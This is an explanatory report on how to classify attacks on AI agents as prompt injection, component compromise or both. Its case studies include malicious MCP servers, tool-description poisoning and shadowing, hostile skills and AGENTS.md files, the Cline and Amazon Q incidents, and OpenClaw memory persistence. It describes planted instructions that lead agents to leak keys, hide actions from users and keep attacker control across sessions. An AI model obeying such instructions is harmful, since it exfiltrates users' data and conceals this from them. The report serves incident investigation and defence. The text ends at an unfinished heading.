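In September 2025, an email tool for agents called postmark-mcp began sending a copy of every message to an outsider. The tool was an MCP server on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Its name and code came from a genuine project by Postmark, an email delivery service. The security firm Koi found the added behaviour and described the package as the first malicious MCP server seen in real use.

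According to Koi, fifteen earlier versions had worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied the developer on every email. When a user asked an agent to send an email, the model would make a normal tool call, and the tool would add the extra recipient. The tool returned its usual confirmation, which gave the model no sign that anything was wrong.

This attack is component compromise without prompt injection. The hostile code arrived in a component, and a program executed it. The attacker did not need to put instructions in the context window, so there was no hostile text to give authority to. A clean version of the package would have stopped the copying, but a model that ignored every instruction from the attacker would not have, because it would still have used the tool to send the user's email.

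Some reporting makes a plugin compromise sound like prompt injection. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* says the new line of code "told agents" to copy the emails, which suggests that a model followed an instruction. But the code itself added the recipient. MITRE lists the case as a rug pull with a poisoned implementation, and none of the nine steps in its entry is prompt injection.

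The case also shows why it can be hard to identify the "legitimate author". The person who uploaded version 1.0.16 apparently shipped what they intended. But Postmark says it had no involvement and had not published its own MCP server on npm. Users who thought they had Postmark's tool were relying on an impersonator from the start. Even users who knew who the uploader was had installed the tool to send email, not to copy it to the developer. Comparing what the package did with what it claimed to do classifies the attack correctly for both groups.

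The technical evidence is much stronger than the estimates of damage. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a public record of the package, also identifies version 1.0.16 as the first malicious version. Koi assumed that 20% of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and from that guessed that about 300 organisations were using it and that it could be copying 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Paubox reports only 1,643 downloads in total before the package was removed, little more than one week at Koi's rate. Downloads are also a poor count of victims, because one person can download a package several times.

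ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) gives September 15 as the package's upload date and September 17 as the release date of the malicious version. If both dates are right, the package was harmless for only about two days, which left users less time to come to trust it than Koi's account suggests.

### Where the test falters

The checks work best when the harm has one cause, and they can fail when an attacker includes a backup. Suppose a malicious plugin contains code that steals the firm's files and a tool description that tells the model to send them out. Replacing the plugin would stop both, but if the model ignored the description, the code would still steal the files. The table would classify this as component compromise alone, although the description could have worked without the code. Truong-Le and colleagues avoid this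 by counting two attacks when one depends on the model following instructions and the other on executable code, even if both arrive in the same file.

The error is worse if the backup uses a different route. For example, a malicious plugin might copy the files while a hostile email independently causes the model to send them. Neither replacing the plugin nor ignoring the email would stop the theft by itself, so both checks come out as "no" and the table wrongly puts the attack under "something else".

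An investigator can use four runs to test whether the malicious plugin and the hostile email were each sufficient to cause the harm. The first is the incident itself, in which the plugin is malicious and the model can follow the email. The component check replaces the plugin with an honest one, the text check makes the model ignore the email, and the fourth run makes both changes. If the harm occurs in the first three runs but not the fourth, the plugin and the email were each sufficient, so both labels apply. If the harm still occurs in the fourth run, the investigator needs to look for another cause.

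A single score for each cause can lose this information. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a tool that reruns an agent from a chosen step and estimates how much interacting causes contributed, using Shapley values, which average what a cause adds over every order in which the causes could be introduced. The plugin and the email each get a value of one half whether each can do the harm alone or the attack needs both. But removing one cause stops the attack only if it needs both, so an investigator should keep the results of the separate runs.

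Remote MCP servers cause a different problem because the operator may supply both a tool and the data it returns. Suppose the mail assistant looks up a supplier through such a server, and the result contains a hostile instruction. The operator may have written it, or someone may have put it in the supplier's entry without the operator's knowledge. The text that reaches the model can be identical in both cases, but MITRE would call the first a poisoned runtime response and the second hostile data retrieved by an uncompromised tool.

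The investigator can still establish prompt injection with the text check, but the firm may have no uncompromised version of the server to use for the component check. The firm cannot inspect the operator's program, which may have changed since the attack. The server's logs, the edit history of the supplier's entry and the results that other customers received could help. Until the operator provides such evidence, the investigator should record prompt injection as established and component compromise as undetermined.

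Missing logs can prevent either check. MITRE advises logging the tools that an agent calls, and PromptRiskDB reproduces this advice. Those logs are necessary but not sufficient. A tool log from a postmark-mcp victim would contain a normal request to send an email, with no trace of the extra recipient. In an injection case, the log might contain the harmful request without the text that prompted it. An investigator also needs the context window, the installed versions and a record of what the tools did.

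Some of that evidence may be outside the victim's control. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an injection attack that researchers demonstrated on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it had access to a user's Gmail. The agent provider's servers sent out the stolen data, so the user's browser and the company's computers might have no record of the transfer. Victims can also destroy evidence. Koi and Postmark told users to remove postmark-mcp immediately, which stops the copying, but investigators should save the installed package first because its developer had already deleted the copy on npm.

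Even complete logs do not guarantee an accurate rerun. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, using a fixed program in place of a model. They restored five copies of each state, and the five always behaved identically. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. The differences disappeared once the researchers restored that too.

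Agreement among reruns is therefore weak evidence that they match the original incident. A firm that uses a model on a provider's servers may be unable to reproduce a run exactly. It can instead run the agent many times with the hostile text and many times with the hostile instructions removed, and compare how often the harm occurs. A small difference between the two rates may not be enough to choose a row in the table.

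## Instructions hidden in tool descriptions, skills and configuration files

Hostile text can reach a model inside something the user installed or in a file the agent treats as authoritative. These attacks are the hardest to classify because the model follows the text, which suggests prompt injection, but the text's location suggests a compromised component.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed that a tool's description could be enough to take over an agent. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) used the term "tool poisoning" for placing hostile instructions in a description that the model reads. The term now also covers hostile behaviour in a tool's code.

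The researchers connected a malicious MCP server to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The server offered a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to read a settings file and a private key from the user's computer, pass their contents to the tool in an extra parameter, and not mention this to the user. Cursor's model followed them. The tool's code only returned the sum, so someone checking it for malware would have found little more than an unused parameter. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog did not show the key the model was about to send.

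Invariant Labs described tool poisoning as "a specialized form of indirect prompt injections", and Willison also discussed it as prompt injection that month. The attack was also component compromise, because the server was malicious from the start. A legitimate adding tool would not have had those instructions in its description, and a model that ignored them would only have added the numbers. The answer to both counterfactual checks is "yes", so both labels apply.

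Invariant Labs also warned of rug pulls, in which a server's operator adds hostile instructions to a tool's description after the user has approved the tool. An investigator therefore needs the description that was in the context window during the attack.

In another demonstration, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server with a tool for sending email and a malicious server with a tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description contained an instruction about how to use the email tool. When the user asked the agent to send an email, the model addressed it to the attacker, even though the user had named a different recipient. Invariant Labs called this shadowing, and it did not require the user to use the adding tool.

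Shadowing can mislead an investigator who starts from the tool calls. The log shows a call to a trusted email tool with the wrong address. If the investigator replaces the email server with a clean copy, the attack still works, so it may look as if no component was compromised. The investigator therefore has to check every component whose text was in the context window, including those the agent never called.

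### Why skills are harder to classify

An instruction to read a private key is out of place in a tool description, which only has to explain a tool. But a skill consists of instructions the agent is meant to follow, so asking whether the model obeyed text it should have treated as data no longer distinguishes an attack from normal use.

Li and colleagues point out that malicious skills also defeat defences that prioritise some text over other text, because the skill is already among the text the model is meant to trust. Recognising a hostile instruction requires knowing what the skill is supposed to do, and they consider the usual short description too weak a standard.

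Suppose the mail assistant's invoice skill contains an instruction to send a copy of every invoice to an outside address. This may be what the firm is paying for if the skill belongs to an archiving service, but if the publisher says only that the skill records invoices, the instruction is probably meant to steal them.

An attacker may have written the whole skill, including sensible instructions for its advertised job. When applying the text check, the investigator should therefore imagine a model that ignores only the instructions that an honest skill with the same advertised purpose would not contain. If the model ignored all of the attacker's instructions, the agent would not use the skill at all, and nearly every malicious skill would count as prompt injection.

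In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated a skill presented as a GIF converter. Its script downloaded and ran ransomware while returning normal output to the agent. A legitimate converter would also include an instruction to run its script, so this was component compromise without prompt injection. The invoice skill that secretly sends copies counts as both, because a legitimate version would not include an instruction to do that.

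The rule does not settle every case. If the publisher's description is only "helps with accounting", an investigator cannot tell from it whether sending copies is part of the job. An instruction to hide this step from the user would be good evidence that sending them is not.

### Direct and indirect injection in skills

Li and colleagues use "direct injection" for hostile instructions in the skill file itself and "indirect injection" for those in outside material that the skill retrieves. NIST would call neither direct, since it reserves that word for instructions from the main user.

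With direct injection, instructions in a skill's description have a wider reach than instructions in its body. The host loads every installed skill's description at startup, so hostile text there can affect the agent even if nobody uses the skill. A reviewer who reads the body carefully but skims the description may miss that text.

With indirect injection, the skill may be benign, and the attack is then prompt injection alone. But an attacker can also write a skill that sends the agent to a page the attacker controls.

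According to Li and colleagues, researchers at Air Security submitted a harmless-looking skill to a community repository in June 2026, and the maintainers reviewed and accepted it. The researchers then advertised the skill on Instagram to people in non-technical jobs. The skill directed agents to an outside documentation page. The researchers later put hostile instructions on that page and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. Every scanner they tried had found nothing wrong with the skill.

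Li and colleagues classify this as indirect injection combined with a change after installation. It was also component compromise, because the researchers built the skill to deliver instructions from a page they controlled. The skill's own files never changed, so comparing them with the reviewed version would not have revealed the attack. An investigator would have to find out who ran the page and whether it had changed.

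Air Security examined 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822 of them, about one in eight, relied on instructions from at least one outside source that could change. Those are skills that someone could attack this way, whether or not anyone has.

### What the user approves and what the skill receives

Li and colleagues use the term "consent gap" for the difference between what a user approves and what a skill can do. The user has reason to expect only the actions that the skill's author declares in its description and optional fields, but the skill's instructions can lead the agent to take any action available to it. Li and colleagues write the gap as *A* \ *D*, the set of all available actions (*A*) minus the declared ones (*D*).

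For the GIF converter, *D* would include reading and writing images. On an ordinary computer, *A* might also include downloading programs and encrypting the user's files. A sandbox narrows the gap by shrinking *A*. A more honest description narrows it by expanding *D*, but only if the user reads the description.

Benign skills also have a consent gap, so the gap is not evidence of an attack. It helps explain how much damage a malicious skill can do once installed.

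Li and colleagues place the gap in a larger scheme of 19 attack scenarios, arranged in three layers:

| Layer | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Delivery and trust | Supply-chain compromise and abuse of the user's consent |
| Runtime attack | Prompt injection, code execution and data theft |
| Persistent and lateral impact | Changes to an agent's memory or configuration, and the spread of hostile instructions to other agents |

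An attack can pass through all three layers, so the scheme allows both labels. Data theft fits less well in the runtime layer because it can result from either prompt injection or hostile code.

Li and colleagues mapped seven documented incidents, several of them demonstrations by researchers, to the scheme's 19 scenarios. The incidents covered 11 scenarios, so the scheme is partly a forecast. Li and colleagues found no documented case of hostile instructions spreading from a skill to other agents.

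A malicious skill can also write instructions into a file that the agent reads at the start of every session, so the agent may keep following them after the user deletes the skill. The route for these instructions is still the skill, just as the hostile invoice was the route for the mail assistant's saved reminder.

### Skill-injection experiments

Li and colleagues cite early experiments by Schmotz and colleagues in which three lines of text in a skill were enough to redirect an agent. But more capable agents can skip a step that does not help with the task, or read an added script and refuse to run it.

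Hao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *One Skill, Two Masters*, tested an attack designed to overcome this resistance. They attached the harmful action to a function useful for the user's task, such as checking a spreadsheet for formula errors. The skill's text described the function and how to call it, while the harmful code was in a separate file.

The researchers prepared five versions of each skill. Depending on the version, the hidden code disclosed data, altered a record, made an extra business submission, deleted a resource or disabled an audit. All the targets were test files and mock services. An AI agent built the skills without seeing the tasks in the final test, and the researchers made no changes afterwards.

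The experiments used 46 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark where each task has its own skills, and 44 from Skill-Inject, where the tasks share 17 skills. Each combination of task and harm was run twice. The table shows how often the harm occurred in at least one of the two runs, and how often the agent also completed the user's task in the same run.

| Agent and model | SkillsBench: harm | SkillsBench: harm and task completed | Skill-Inject: harm | Skill-Inject: harm and task completed |
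|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Agents with DeepSeek Pro | 88% | 59% | 96% | 89% |
| Claude Code with Haiku 5.5 | 71% | 61% | 78% | 78% |
| Codex with GPT-6 Luna | 69% | 41% | 86% | 85% |
| Antigravity with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71% | 52% | 71% | 63% |

These figures overstate the risk in any single run because an attack had two chances to succeed. Two chances are still a reasonable test of something people install and use repeatedly. The results also show that a finished task is poor evidence that a skill is safe.

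Hao and colleagues then compared their attack with two older ones. They used Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 because it had strongly resisted attacks in their experiments. On 25 tasks, their attack caused harm in 72% of cases. An attack modelled on Skill-Inject, which added both text and a script, succeeded in 45%, and an adapted version of SkillJect in 13%. The agent read the added source code in about half of the runs with the older attacks but in only 6% of the runs with the new one. The comparison may understate SkillJect's effectiveness, because the method normally uses feedback from test runs to improve an attack, and this feedback was much more limited here.

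Hao and colleagues describe skill injection as a form of indirect prompt injection, but their control condition makes that label doubtful for this attack. Their control skills had the same text and useful function but took no harmful action, so a legitimate skill could contain every instruction that the agent followed. The text check therefore leaves those instructions in place, and the hidden code still does the harm. This makes the attack component compromise without prompt injection.

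There is a reasonable argument for adding the second label. The attackers inserted the text into an existing skill to get agents to run their code, and it made the attack more successful. With DeepSeek Pro on SkillsBench, removing the usage guide lowered the rate of harm from 88% to 80%, and removing the function from the skill's description lowered it to 77%. But the attack usually worked with either one removed, and the researchers did not test removing both. Moving the harmful code into the file that the agent was more likely to read had a larger effect, lowering the rate to 69%. The high success rates are therefore mainly evidence that agents run hostile code they have not read, and weaker evidence of how often models obey openly hostile text.

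### How many skills are malicious?

The most widely quoted figure, that 26.1% of skills contain a vulnerability, comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025, then removed duplicates, very short skills, skills in languages other than English and skills whose repositories had disappeared. They analysed the remaining 31,132 and flagged 8,126. Li and colleagues incorrectly report that the study scanned all 42,447.

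The researchers' system combined fixed rules with language-model filters to select possible problems, then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each one. They checked the system against 200 hand-labelled skills. About 87% of the skills it flagged were vulnerable, and it found about 83% of the vulnerable ones. Allowing for these errors and for differences between repeated runs, they estimated the true share of vulnerable skills at 23% to 30%.

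"Vulnerable" here covers deliberate malware, careless programming and patterns that could be dangerous in some circumstances, because the system could not reliably distinguish between them. A skill could count because it stole passwords or because its author did not specify an exact version of a library. Liu and colleagues reported that 5.2% of skills had patterns that strongly suggested malicious intent, but they had assigned each pattern's severity in advance and did not confirm anyone's intent.

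Liu and colleagues found that the most common problem was ways of leaking data, in 13.3% of skills, followed by excessive privileges, in 11.8%. Li and colleagues cite this study for the claim that prompt injection is the most common problem, but the study does not show that.

Confirmed malicious skills are much rarer. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined 98,380 skills, identified 4,287 as suspicious, and confirmed 157 of those as malicious by testing their behaviour, or about one in 630 of the total. The count excludes flaws caused by negligence. The true number could be higher, since a malicious skill that did not look suspicious would not have been tested.

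Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, separated vulnerable skills from malicious ones more directly. They searched a random sample of 17,022 skills from one marketplace for those that exposed passwords, keys or other credentials. After running suspicious skills in a sandbox with fake credentials, three reviewers classified 437 as vulnerable and 83 as malicious. Most of the accidental exposures came from scripts that printed secrets in their debugging output, which the host then added to the context window. An attacker might exploit such a script, but the script's author has not compromised the skill.

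About 0.5% of the skills in that sample were malicious, three times the rate among the 98,380 skills, even though Chen and colleagues looked only for credential leaks. The studies used different collections and methods, and the credential study's marketplace snapshot included old skills as well as current ones, so there is no reliable single rate for all skills.

A single campaign can also quickly change the totals. In February 2026, the security company Antiy linked at least 1,184 malicious skills on the ClawHub marketplace to twelve publisher accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. Koi had disclosed the campaign a few days earlier. The attackers copied the style of popular names and inflated download counts. The skills installed programs that stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallet data. Li and colleagues write at one point that the campaign "compromised" these skills, but their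 fuller account describes attackers publishing new malicious skills rather than taking over legitimate ones.

Some counts treat copies of a skill as separate skills. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 cases on ClawHub that researchers confirmed by hand, including copies under different names or authors. The researchers had not reviewed everything their tools flagged, so 76 was not a total for the marketplace.

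These counts also cannot be used as counts of prompt injection. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 (86%) presented malware as a prerequisite that the user or agent had to install before starting the advertised task. The attack begins with prompt injection if the agent follows that instruction, but if a person follows it, the attacker has deceived the person and the model may have had no part in the attack. Attacks that rely on text alone seem uncommon. Chen and colleagues found that 3.1% of their cases used prompt injection without executable code.

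### An AGENTS.md file in the downloads folder

An AGENTS.md file contains instructions for coding agents, such as how to test a project. Codex reads it automatically when someone starts the agent in the same folder. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported a hostile AGENTS.md file in the downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions to install a malicious npm package. Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, stopped the installation before any code ran.

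Nobody knows how the file got into the downloads folder. The company showed that a web page could have put it there, because many browsers let a page save a file to that folder without a click. In *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, the security engineer Marc David (2026) reports that when the news site BleepingComputer tested this, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but displayed a download notification, while Brave asked for approval. For the attack to work, someone must also start an agent in that folder.

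In Forever Security's tests, Codex followed the customer's file in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless program in place of the malware. Against Claude Code, the researchers used a different file of their own, which exposed a login token about half the time. The two rates do not show which agent is safer, because the attacks were different.

KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) notes that nobody has independently checked Forever Security's figures. The company's estimate of how many people are exposed is also unclear. It says in one passage that half the companies it measured had employees using these agents, and in another that about half its customers run an agent inside the downloads folder, which is a much more specific habit.

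The argument for calling this prompt injection alone is that nobody installed the file. If a web page saved it, the file was an outsider's text that the agent happened to read, like a hostile email. The agent worked as its developer intended, and the attacker altered none of its components.

The argument for adding component compromise is that an AGENTS.md file has more authority than an email. Prompt Security's *When Your Repo Starts Talking* argues that the file is more than documentation, because software may treat its instructions as authoritative. The company's researchers used such a file to make an agent email internal data to an outsider. On this view, someone who plants an AGENTS.md file has tampered with the agent's configuration, much as if they had changed a plugin.

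How much authority an agent gives a file is a separate question from how the file reached the agent. A file that a web page saves on its own is not a component, no matter how much authority the agent gives it, because nobody chose to install or connect it.

The text check gives a clear result, because Codex would not have tried to install the package if the model had ignored the hostile instructions. The result of the component check depends on what the investigator replaces. The attack would still work with a clean copy of Codex, which would read the same file. Replacing AGENTS.md with a clean version would stop the attack, but that replacement assumes the file is a component, which is the point in dispute. Before running the check, the investigator therefore needs a definition of a component that settles whether the file is one.

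If the file arrived through a web page, the attack is prompt injection without component compromise. Both labels apply if a developer chose to download a project whose AGENTS.md file an attacker had altered, or if a malicious skill wrote the file. Forever Security could not trace the customer's file, so investigators should record prompt injection as established and component compromise as undetermined.

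That result applies only to the planted file. In the company's tests, the agent then installed the npm package and added a tool server to Codex's settings, so that the server would load in later sessions in any folder. The package is a malicious component, so installing it is a new step that counts as component compromise.

A hostile configuration file can do harm without prompt injection. Google Cloud describes a malicious file that the code editor Visual Studio Code reads when a user opens a project folder, which causes hostile code to be downloaded. An ordinary program processes that file, so no model has to follow it. Claude Code once had a similar weakness, CVE-2026-21852, which Anthropic has fixed. A setting in a project's configuration could make the program send its traffic, including login tokens, to an attacker's server. The file that Forever Security wrote for Claude Code was meant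 to redirect traffic in the same way, but it worked only if the model followed the text. A model that ignored hostile instructions would have stopped that attack, but not one that used the configuration setting.

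## Attacks that combine injected text with compromised or faulty software

When an attack starts as prompt injection and ends as component compromise, or the reverse, an investigator should label each stage separately, then identify the point of entry and the stage that caused the harm.

A new stage of an attack begins when the attacker's material changes route or mechanism, or reaches another system. Suppose the mail assistant follows an instruction in an invoice to install a malicious plugin, and the plugin's code then copies the firm's files. The installation is prompt injection, and the copying is component compromise.

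Analysts should apply the two checks on cause to each stage's own result, not to the final loss. If the model had ignored the invoice, it would not have installed the plugin, so testing against the final loss would label the copying as prompt injection too, even though no model took part in it.

The point of entry is the first stage at which the attacker gained something they were not entitled to. A harmful stage is one at which a victim lost data, money or control, and an incident with several victims can have more than one.

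### Cline: from a bug report to an unauthorised release

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added an automated job to their GitHub repository. The job used Anthropic's Claude to sort incoming bug reports, which GitHub calls issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue. The job put each issue's title into Claude's context window, and Claude could run commands.

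In *Clinejection* (2026), security researcher Adnan Khan showed that a hostile title could lead Claude to install a package containing an attacker's code. Claude did this in every test on a copy of the repository. The job that ran Claude had few permissions, but it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published Cline's nightly releases. The attacker's code could plant altered files in the cache, and when the release job loaded them, they could steal the tokens Cline used to publish its software.

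Khan reported the flaw privately on January 1, 2026, tried to reach the company on three later dates, and published the details on February 9. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On February 17, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program with an added script that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that runs on the user's computer. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. In *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, Likhith (2026) counts about 4,000 downloads of the altered version.

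| Stage | Classification | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude reads a hostile issue title and installs a package | Prompt injection | A copy of the title, and Khan's tests with similar titles |
| The package's code plants altered files in the cache | Component compromise | Khan's account of how the cache could be attacked |
| The release job loads the files, which steal the npm token | Component compromise | Unusual failures in the release job from January 31 to February 3 |
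| Someone publishes version 2.3.0 with the token | Neither: use of a stolen credential | Cline's account, and a manual upload in place of the usual automated one |
| Users install version 2.3.0 and receive OpenClaw | Component compromise, through the supply chain | The added script in the published package |

The attack therefore began with prompt injection and affected users through component compromise. The first very likely led to the second, though this is not fully documented. Cline's post-mortem explains how an injection could have exposed the token but does not record the theft. Khan, writing before the altered release, called the issue-sorting job only the "most obvious path" to the tampering visible in the release job.

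The best evidence is a deleted issue that Bargury (2026) recovered from a public archive of GitHub activity and described in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*. An unknown account had opened the issue on January 28, twelve days before Khan published the flaw, and closed it about five minutes later. The issue's title closely resembled text in Khan's test repository, which was public at the time. Bargury attributed the token theft and the altered release to this account with high confidence, but could not recover the scripts it had used. Those scripts, or a log of how Claude responded to the issue, would make the attribution much firmer.

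Cline says the release delivered no malicious code, since OpenClaw is a legitimate project and Cline's main program was identical to the one in the previous release. But Likhith calls the script malicious because OpenClaw has broad access to the computer and can keep running after the user removes Cline. Version 2.3.0 was a compromised component even if OpenClaw did no damage, because a legitimate release would not have installed a second agent without asking.

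Khan had warned that a malicious update could reach millions of developers through Cline's extensions for code editors. Cline checked those extensions and found no unauthorised releases, so the 4,000 downloads are a better indication of the attack's scale.

GitHub's advisory for users, *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), attributes the release to a compromised token, which correctly describes the stage that affected them. The injected text had reached the agent that sorted Cline's issues, so users would not have found it in their own agents' context windows.

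### Amazon Q: a prompt inside an altered release

Amazon Q Developer is a coding agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that is also available as an extension for Visual Studio Code. In July 2025, an attacker altered the extension so that it would start the agent with hostile instructions.

The attack began in CodeBuild, an AWS service that builds software automatically. *Memory Dump Issue in AWS CodeBuild* (AWS, 2025) explains that the attacker extracted a repository token from a build's memory. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the token had wider permissions than it needed, and the attacker used it to add malicious code that AWS then included in a release.

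Zenity's *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* dates the malicious changes to July 13 and the release of version 1.84.0, which contained them, to July 17. The code was supposed to start Amazon Q's command-line agent with permission to use every tool without asking. The accompanying prompt instructed the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon's developers removed the code the next day and released version 1.85.0 about 31 hours after 1.84.0.

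The prompt apparently never reached a model. AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the malicious code and that no customer's systems had changed. According to the more precise vulnerability description in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), the code ran when the extension started, but the error prevented it from calling the agent.

The attacker thus got in through an ordinary attack on a build service, without prompt injection. The altered release was component compromise, and the prompt it sent was an attempted injection. If the deletion had worked, it would have met both definitions, because it required both a compromised extension to send the prompt and a model that followed it.

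The code would have submitted the prompt as a user request, although the user had not written it. The MITRE case study that PromptRiskDB reproduces labels this step as direct injection. That label matches the prompt's role in the context window but not NIST's definition, under which the main user supplies the instructions. According to the case study, the agent was also started with the prompt. Given AWS's findings, however, an incident record should list this stage as attempted.

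AWS does not say how many people installed version 1.84.0. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025) puts the number of exposed users at nearly a million and credits safeguards with preventing damage. That number is not a count of people who installed the altered version, and the syntax error was a fault in the attacker's code, not a safeguard.

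The fault may have been deliberate. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that the attacker wanted to expose "security theater", and SC Media reports that the attacker claimed to have made the prompt ineffective on purpose. Even if this is true, the release was compromised, because someone changed it without authorization.

### langchain-core: an honest component with a bug

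LangChain is a widely used framework for building applications on language models. In December 2025, its maintainers disclosed CVE-2025-68664, a serious flaw in its central library, langchain-core, which nobody had tampered with.

The flaw was in how LangChain saved and reloaded data. LangChain marks its internal objects with a reserved key when it saves them and uses the key to recognise them when it reloads them. Two functions failed to escape this key when it appeared in ordinary data, so an attacker who could insert the key into that data could make LangChain load it as one of its own objects. Depending on the object, this could reveal passwords and access keys or make the application contact an outside server.

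Injected text can reach this bug through the model's output. The maintainers' advisory, GitHub's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025), identifies certain fields in a model's response as the most common way in. An attack of this kind has two stages:

- The model follows the attacker's instructions and puts hostile data into a response field. This is prompt injection.
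- LangChain saves and reloads the field, and the bug turns the data into a trusted object. This is exploitation of a vulnerability, and neither label applies.

For the component check, the untampered version is the original library, including its bug. The attack still works with that version, so it did not depend on a compromised component. A fixed version, 1.2.5 or 0.3.81, would stop the attack, but that would show only that the old version was vulnerable, not that anyone had tampered with it.

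A CVE number does not show whether a component was vulnerable or compromised, since both the vulnerable langchain-core and the compromised Amazon Q extension received one. The description of the weakness is more useful. stack.watch's *Amazon Q Developer VS Code Extension Code Injection in v1.84.0* lists "embedded malicious code", while the LangChain advisory lists unsafe loading of untrusted data.

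One attack can involve both faulty and compromised components. Cline's issue-sorting job was vulnerable when Claude read the malicious title, and the AWS build service was vulnerable when the attacker extracted the token. In each case, the attacker used a legitimate but faulty system to compromise something else. An attacker could use the LangChain bug in the same way if it let them run code and rewrite installed files. Cyata (2025), the security company that discovered the bug, thought code execution was possible under some conditions but had not found a way to trigger it through loading alone.

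An attacker can exploit the bug without prompt injection. The advisory lists twelve affected uses of LangChain, including some where an application loads untrusted data that no model wrote. To determine whether an attack involved prompt injection, an investigator has to trace the hostile data back to its source.

Cyata reported the flaw on December 4, and the maintainers published an advisory on December 23. They also changed a default setting that had allowed reloaded data to retrieve secrets from the application's environment. Cyata says LangChain had about 98 million downloads in the preceding month, but that figure doesn't measure how many applications were exposed. Neither Cyata nor the maintainers describe an attack on a real application.

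### OpenClaw: instructions that outlast a web page

On February 3, 2026, McCauley, Schulz and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer showed in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* how one web page could gain lasting control of OpenClaw. When a user asked the agent to summarise the page, the model followed instructions in it and ran a script from the researchers' server. OpenClaw did not ask the user for approval.

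The script added instructions to HEARTBEAT.md, a file in OpenClaw's workspace folder. OpenClaw includes this file in the system instructions for every new chat and, by default, carries out any tasks listed there every 30 minutes. The added instructions were to check the researchers' server for further commands, so the researchers could keep controlling the agent after the user had closed the page. This was a demonstration, with no reported victims.

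A second team, at Zenity, found similar weaknesses. *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* describes how injected text led the agent to connect a chat service that an attacker controlled. An attacker could also change SOUL.md, which stores lasting context, and use scheduled tasks to keep the changes in place.

In HiddenLayer's demonstration, the attack began with prompt injection, when the agent followed instructions on a web page. The script was ordinary malicious code. The agent ran it once but did not install it, so it was not a component. The later sessions are harder to classify because the hostile instructions came from the agent's own files.

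By then the attacker's text also had more authority. OpenClaw labels some outside content as untrusted, but Terra Security's *We Asked OpenClaw How to Hack It. It Gave Us the Blueprint* points out that it does not label workspace files this way. Text from a web page can therefore reappear among the system instructions. An investigator who saw only a later session might conclude that the user wrote the hostile text or that OpenClaw shipped with it.

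### When the agent itself is compromised

OpenClaw's maintainers hold users responsible for workspace files. Their policy, as revised in *docs(security): clarify workspace memory trust boundary*, classifies memory files as trusted on the grounds that anyone who can edit them is already past the security boundary. OpenClaw also does not accept vulnerability reports for attacks that rely on prompt injection alone.

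Terra Security challenged this position with a skill that was harmless when the user installed it. During setup, the skill asked the user to add a line to HEARTBEAT.md that made the agent regularly run the skill's update routine. The skill's author could later send hostile instructions through an update. The maintainers replied that the user had chosen to trust the author. Terra Security argued that the user had approved only what the skill contained at installation.

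The policy determines what the maintainers will treat as a bug in OpenClaw, but it doesn't imply that an agent is sound after an attacker has changed its files. If anything, it supports calling the agent compromised, because it makes these files a trusted part of the installation, and altering a trusted part is compromise.

An agent should be called compromised, however, only when an attacker has changed something that controls its work in general. Standing instructions, permissions and connections to other services are configuration of this kind, and an attacker who changes them without the deployer's approval has made the agent itself a compromised component. Notes that the agent looks up when they seem relevant are stored content, and hostile text in them does not by itself make the agent compromised. The reminder that the mail assistant saved from a hostile invoice, for example, was still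 outside content.

HEARTBEAT.md meets this test. Unlike the stray AGENTS.md file in a downloads folder, it belongs to an installation that the user chose. In the later sessions, restoring the user's own version of the file would stop the attack, and so would a model that ignored the added instructions. Both labels therefore apply to those sessions, although the attacker got in through prompt injection alone. There was no supply-chain compromise, because nobody had altered OpenClaw before it reached the user.

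Secure systems often prevent a program from changing its own instructions while it runs, and McCauley and colleagues recommend similar protection for an agent's instructions, skills and tools. Their recommendation supports treating an instruction file as part of the agent, even though it contains ordinary prose.

The test is less clear for a product that loads every saved memory into every conversation, because each memory then works much like a standing instruction. In that case, the investigator should record which text changed, who changed it and where the host placed it, so that others can check the classification.

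### Binance: an AI tool with an unclear role

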